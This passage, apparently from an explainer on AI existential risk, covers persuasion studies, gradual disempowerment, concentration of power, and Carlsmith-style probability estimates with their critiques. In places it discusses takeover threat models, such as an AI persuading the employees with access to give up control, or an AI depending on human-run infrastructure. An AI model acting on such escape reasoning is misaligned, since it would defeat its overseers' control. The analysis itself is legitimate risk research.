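Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small average effect, which was 0.034 standard deviations on the three-question measure. If all of it came from the 60 percent who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.057, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. An argument made in passing is much weaker than a long discussion. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations.

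In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But advertisements usually have small effects, so outperforming them is an easier test than beating champion debaters.

These results make it less plausible that a chatbot could secretly change the views of a whole population, at least with the abilities of 2026. They are less reassuring about a system trying to escape control, because it would need to persuade only a few people with the right access. The employees who run an AI system may talk to it for hours every day, which is much closer to the long conversation than to the passing remark, though they would also have training and good reasons to be suspicious. Nobody has shown that AI could persuade such people to give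 up control, and the fading effects suggest that it would have to act soon after persuading them or keep talking to them.

### Extinction is harder than taking control

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or deliberate changes to the climate. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American by the study's lead author, explains that this would be difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The team could not describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively wipe people out, but they could not rule it out either. They concluded that an AI system would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and be able to keep running without people to maintain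 it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks building a superintelligent system would automatically lead to extinction, but it is weaker against the fifth premise, which concerns control. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer influence the future. An AI system that sought control might have no reason to kill everyone, and might have a good reason not to while it needed human workers. RAND's requirements also apply to AI that sets out to cause extinction, while Bostrom's main worry is that people would die as a side effect.

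The fifth premise is plausible but unproven. A superintelligent system's advantages in speed, numbers and research could be very large, and people might give it much of the access it needed. But it would depend for some time on infrastructure that people run, and a single serious mistake could expose it. The premise is much more convincing for a system that has already spread throughout the economy than for one confined to a few data centres.

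### Losing control without a takeover

If AI spreads throughout the economy, people might lose control even if no system ever tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice give people direct influence, but they also have influence because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. AI could gradually remove this need by replacing people in one job after another.

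| | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | AI does the work, and more income goes to the owners of AI and chips |
| State | Governments need taxes and the cooperation of soldiers and officials | AI companies pay most of the taxes, and machines do the enforcing |
| Culture | People create, choose and pass on ideas | AI systems produce and select most of what people read and watch |

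The process could begin when a company replaces some of its staff with AI because it is cheaper. Its competitors have to follow or lose customers. Managers then let AI make more decisions because waiting for human approval slows the company down. As wages become a smaller part of the economy, companies earn less by serving ordinary people and more by serving one another.

The state's incentives change too. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on ordinary people's wages and spending. A general strike would quickly force it to negotiate. If it instead got 90 percent from a dozen AI companies, it could ignore the strike, and it would have more to fear from upsetting the companies. Some states funded by oil have a similar problem, because their rulers depend less on taxpayers' consent.

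The changes can reinforce one another. Companies can use their profits from AI to push for weaker laws, which let them replace more people, and AI-made media can persuade the public that this is normal. People could therefore lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues also think this could happen without any single dramatic advance in AI.

People might willingly transfer authority to a superintelligent system, which the writer Ruxandra Teslo calls "Handover". EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports her account of an engineer at an AI company who expected human authority to disappear and thought this preferable to extinction. Others trust such a system to fix the failures of politics. Teslo objects that people who had given up oversight couldn't know whether the system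 was still acting in their interests, and that later generations would have no choice.

A good objection to this scenario is that strong institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and used the money to benefit its citizens. The reply is that these institutions grew up in societies where most people's cooperation was essential, and nobody knows how long they would last without it. Neither example fully matches the scenario either, since pensioners have working children and Norway still needs its workers.

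Another objection is that people would notice and react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment would anger people while they could still vote. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives political instability as an example of what mass unemployment caused by AI could lead to. Unrest might lead to laws that slow the process, or make governments rely more on automated policing.

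The best objection to this scenario may be that people could ask a trustworthy superintelligence to warn them when they were losing influence and suggest how to keep it. But the scenario depends heavily on who gives AI its instructions. An assistant that faithfully serves a company will help it replace its workers, even if the managers would prefer that no company did so. Advice to individuals doesn't solve this kind of problem unless people can also agree on and enforce common rules.

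There is little evidence so far. Labour's share of American income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, has fallen, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But the decline began decades before AI could do much office work, so AI can't be the only cause and may not yet be an important one.

Labour's share can also fall without lowering pay. If an economy grows from 100 to 110 while labour's share falls from 50 to 49 percent, workers' income still rises from 50 to about 54. Stronger evidence would be a fall in labour's share that was largest where companies used AI most, which would show that AI was reducing the need for workers. It would also have to include signs that governments had become less responsive to the people who lost income, which would show that the reduced need for workers was reducing their political influence.

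### If a few people controlled the system

A superintelligent system might also obey its owners perfectly and still leave almost everyone else powerless. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and clerks, and some of them could refuse. AI systems that did those jobs might not refuse, so a president, a general or the head of an AI company could need far fewer supporters to take control.

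| | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Rule by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power? | One or more AI systems | Companies, governments and AI systems that no longer depend on most people | A few people |
| Do AI systems obey their owners? | No | Mostly | Yes |
| What would help prevent it? | Alignment and containment | Shared limits on what people hand over to AI | Limits on who can command powerful AI, and for what |

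Power could also become concentrated more gradually. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could favour the companies, campaigns and governments that can afford the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, developers would still have influence because they decide which positions their models will argue for. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed quickly because the insertions were so clumsy. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a subtler attempt would be harder to spot but would also change few minds. However, cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents.

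Some measures against AI takeover don't prevent people from using AI to seize power, and could make it easier. A system that always accepts correction is safer than one that resists it, but it would also accept correction from a dictator. Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders, and governments could require several independent people to approve the most dangerous uses. But a system that refuses orders and can't be overridden by its owner also resists human control, so designers would have to decide whose instructions it should follow when people disagree. A small group that had removed every outside check would also have nobody to warn or stop it if it began to lose control of the system.

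## How likely is loss of control, and how are the estimates made?

Nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligent system, so the probability can't be calculated from past cases. People instead estimate it by breaking the argument for the risk into steps and guessing the probability of each, or by asking many experts for an overall guess. The estimates range from practically zero to almost 100 percent, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

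### Multiplying six premises

The best-known calculation is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns show what happens if the first five estimates are all ten percentage points lower or higher.

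| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
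| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **2%** | **12%** |

Carlsmith's own figures multiply out as follows:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

He gave the third premise only 40 percent, partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might be quite effective. He also gave the fifth 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, still falls far short of disempowering everyone.

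Although each guess changes by only ten points, the highest result in the table is almost seven times the lowest. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1 to 40 percent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the same six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his overall estimate was 3 percent, which he raised to about 4 percent after deciding he had been too optimistic about the fourth premise. He called the differences tiny relative to the overall uncertainty.

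### Does the number of steps bias the answer?

Yudkowsky has argued that splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. If someone gives only 90 percent to steps that are certain, an argument with six such steps comes out at 53 percent, and one with twelve at 28 percent.

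Estimating each premise also requires imagining that the earlier ones have come true, which is hard to do. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, existing safety methods would have failed badly, and the fifth premise might look much more likely than it does today. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith accepts this point and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for it.

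*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith starts by asking what would have to go wrong, rather than what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Nate Soares similarly suggests that it may be more natural to see the risk as several separate ways to fail than as one chain. This can make a large difference to the estimate. Three independent ways to fail, each with a 20 percent chance, give a 49 percent chance of failing in at least one of them.

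In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also rewrote the argument with three premises (65, 35 and 20 percent) and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

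Other biases push estimates up. A detailed story can feel more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. "An AI steals money, hires a laboratory and releases a virus" may sound more plausible than "an AI causes a disaster", but the first is only one way for the second to happen. Carlsmith suspects that visions of the future as specific as the one in his own argument usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He also notes that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

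### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four routes and a difficulty with each:

- Technical plateau: AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity because the science is too hard. But AI has improved quickly, and a great deal of talent and money is going into improving it further.
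- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the development of such systems. But a ban needs the whole world's agreement, and every country has a reason to carry on.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. But AI and people may compete for resources, and people's attempts to control AI give it another reason for conflict.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. But every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a person who has to notice the problem and press a switch.

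Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. Suppose a technical plateau has a 10 percent chance of saving us. If it doesn't, a ban has a 20 percent chance. If that fails too, alignment has a 50 percent chance, and if even alignment fails, oversight has a 40 percent chance. The probability of destruction is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 percent.

The paper works through several other sets of guesses.

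| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Most hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Most hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent, because a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence. Even someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus happens would have to think that, if neither does, there is at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. Otherwise, their estimate of the risk would exceed 5 percent (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05).

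Leonard Dung objects that the list may leave out some ways to survive, which would make the result an upper bound. For example, friendly superintelligent systems might restrain hostile ones. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth route. If it had a 30 percent chance of working after the other four had failed, the 22 percent in the worked example would fall to 15 percent. But they doubt that their list misses much. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will skip a party, where few likely reasons remain after illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter.

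The routes can also interfere with one another, since better oversight can make a ban less likely. In one scenario, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity.

The method affects the estimate even for someone with no opinion. A person who answers 50 percent to every question gets 1.6 percent from Carlsmith's six premises and 6 percent from the four routes.

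### What experts say when asked

The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, also asked about extinction in several ways. One version, reported by Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates reasoning models and capable agents.

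The estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject began, attendees gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a slightly altered version of the same question. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most.

Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control in 88 percent of their answers. These results add little independent evidence because the models were trained on human writing, including published surveys. But people who ask a chatbot may get the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among experts.

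The newer *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about a much shorter period. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. They gave misaligned AI about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 9 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. They gave 18 of the study's 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual.

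These figures are less alarming than they look because the definition of a catastrophe is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded at about $160 billion. Even under this definition, the estimates may be too high. Each of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of at least 5 percent, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, a 5 percent chance for each would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 71 percent likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because the risks are probably correlated, and they describe the numbers as a summary of beliefs.

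The table lists each estimate with its outcome and date to make comparison easier. The forecasting tournament in the table brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | to 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | no end date | 5% (median), 16% (mean) |
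| Forecasting tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues | Extinction caused by AI | this century | about 3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from misaligned AI, with losses of $100 billion enough to qualify | to late 2030 | 17%, or 9% with precautions |
| Cappelen and colleagues, moderate optimist | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of all meaningful choice | a few thousand years | 6% |

None of these is exactly an estimate of loss of control. Cappelen and colleagues exclude futures in which AI rules politically but lets people run their own lives, and counting those would raise their estimate. The length of the period matters just as much, since a constant risk of one in a thousand each year adds up to about 4 percent by 2070 but 63 percent over a thousand years.

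Well-known individuals disagree even more than the surveys suggest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Yann LeCun at zero, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 percent and Yudkowsky at almost 100. It also describes two camps of experts, who see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The heads of several AI companies have given figures of about 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build it. These estimates may not all refer to the same event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei describing the outcome as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include misuse or war.

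Interviews reveal more about people's reasons than a single numerical estimate does. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use, which would leave outside forecasters with less evidence.

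The interviews can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent agreed to take part. They looked for people who had worked on self-improving AI or related subjects, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through professional contacts and recommendations.

### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they used to. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares several forecasts.

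| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at every task (survey median) | 2060, in 2022 | 2047, in 2023 |
| AI fully automates human labour (survey median) | 2164, in 2022 | 2116, in 2023 |
| AGI, as the forecasting site Metaculus defines it | about 2070, in 2020 | about 2033, in early 2026 |

The first two rows show how much wording matters. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the researchers' date for full automation is 69 years later. Part of that gap is reasonable, since employers take time to adopt a technology, but 69 years is a very long time. Metaculus has an earlier date partly because it needs a checkable definition, which makes the milestone narrower and easier to reach.

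Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI sooner still. In early 2026, they put it one to four years away, according to Sarma and colleagues. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

These leaders know more than most people about unreleased systems, but their companies also benefit when investors and recruits believe that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that spend the most on AI often make the boldest predictions about it, so their spending is not independent evidence that the predictions are right. A company may also spend heavily only because it fears that a rival will reach AGI first.

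Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can disagree completely about the danger, because it also depends on whether people can build safe systems, whether they deploy unsafe ones and whether they can recover from the damage. In Carlsmith's calculation, the arrival date mainly affects the first premise. Someone who was certain of that premise but changed nothing else would get 8 percent instead of 5, and someone who was also certain of the second would get 10 percent. The date also matters indirectly, because an early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe.

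### How far can the numbers be trusted?

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction against daily results, as weather forecasters do to learn from their mistakes. Sarma and colleagues note that experts also have no track record on AGI that would show how far to trust them. Success with short-term questions may not carry over to these forecasts. In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of the year in which they were asked.

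Very confident estimates deserve the most suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance of a flaw in the argument has to go into the total:

overall risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

The strong optimist's four routes leave a risk of 0.01 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that this reasoning is flawed, and the risk would then be 10 percent, the overall risk is about 0.5 percent, or roughly fifty times as high. The same adjustment lowers very high estimates. Someone who calculates a 95 percent chance of disaster, but sees a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed and a 10 percent risk if it is, should put the overall risk at 78 percent.

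*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that such rough numbers have some value because people who manage risks often have nothing better. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and it relies on some view of the odds.

We can't tell from the estimates whether the risk is nearer 3 percent or 15 percent. They are more useful for testing whether a person's views are consistent. For example, someone who accepts Carlsmith's first two premises but puts the total risk below 1 percent has to give the third, fourth and fifth a probability of only about 20 percent each. That position is defensible but needs reasons to be confident that each of those three premises is unlikely.

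### Do these risks distract from present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues recount that in June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on existential risk, questioned how much serious attention such worries deserve. Lawmakers, journalists and funders have limited time and money, and critics think a probability that changes with the mood of the person estimating it should not divert those resources from people whom AI already harms.

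This objection about priorities assumes that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other. The experts on the 2025 panel didn't treat the problems as competing. Their five most severe risks included false information, the concentration of power, and dangerous AI capabilities, and no risk was a top-three concern for more than 27 percent of them.

Some precautions also help with both. Saeri and colleagues note that one model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce several risks at once. Rules requiring a company to report when its AI agents break into other people's computers would help victims today and give warning of worse failures later.

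But work on present harms and work on loss of control do sometimes compete for resources. Research on how to switch off a superintelligent system doesn't help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan, and a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both problems. How to divide them depends on the size and probability of each harm, and on how much an extra inspector would reduce it. None of these surveys measured the effect of an extra inspector.
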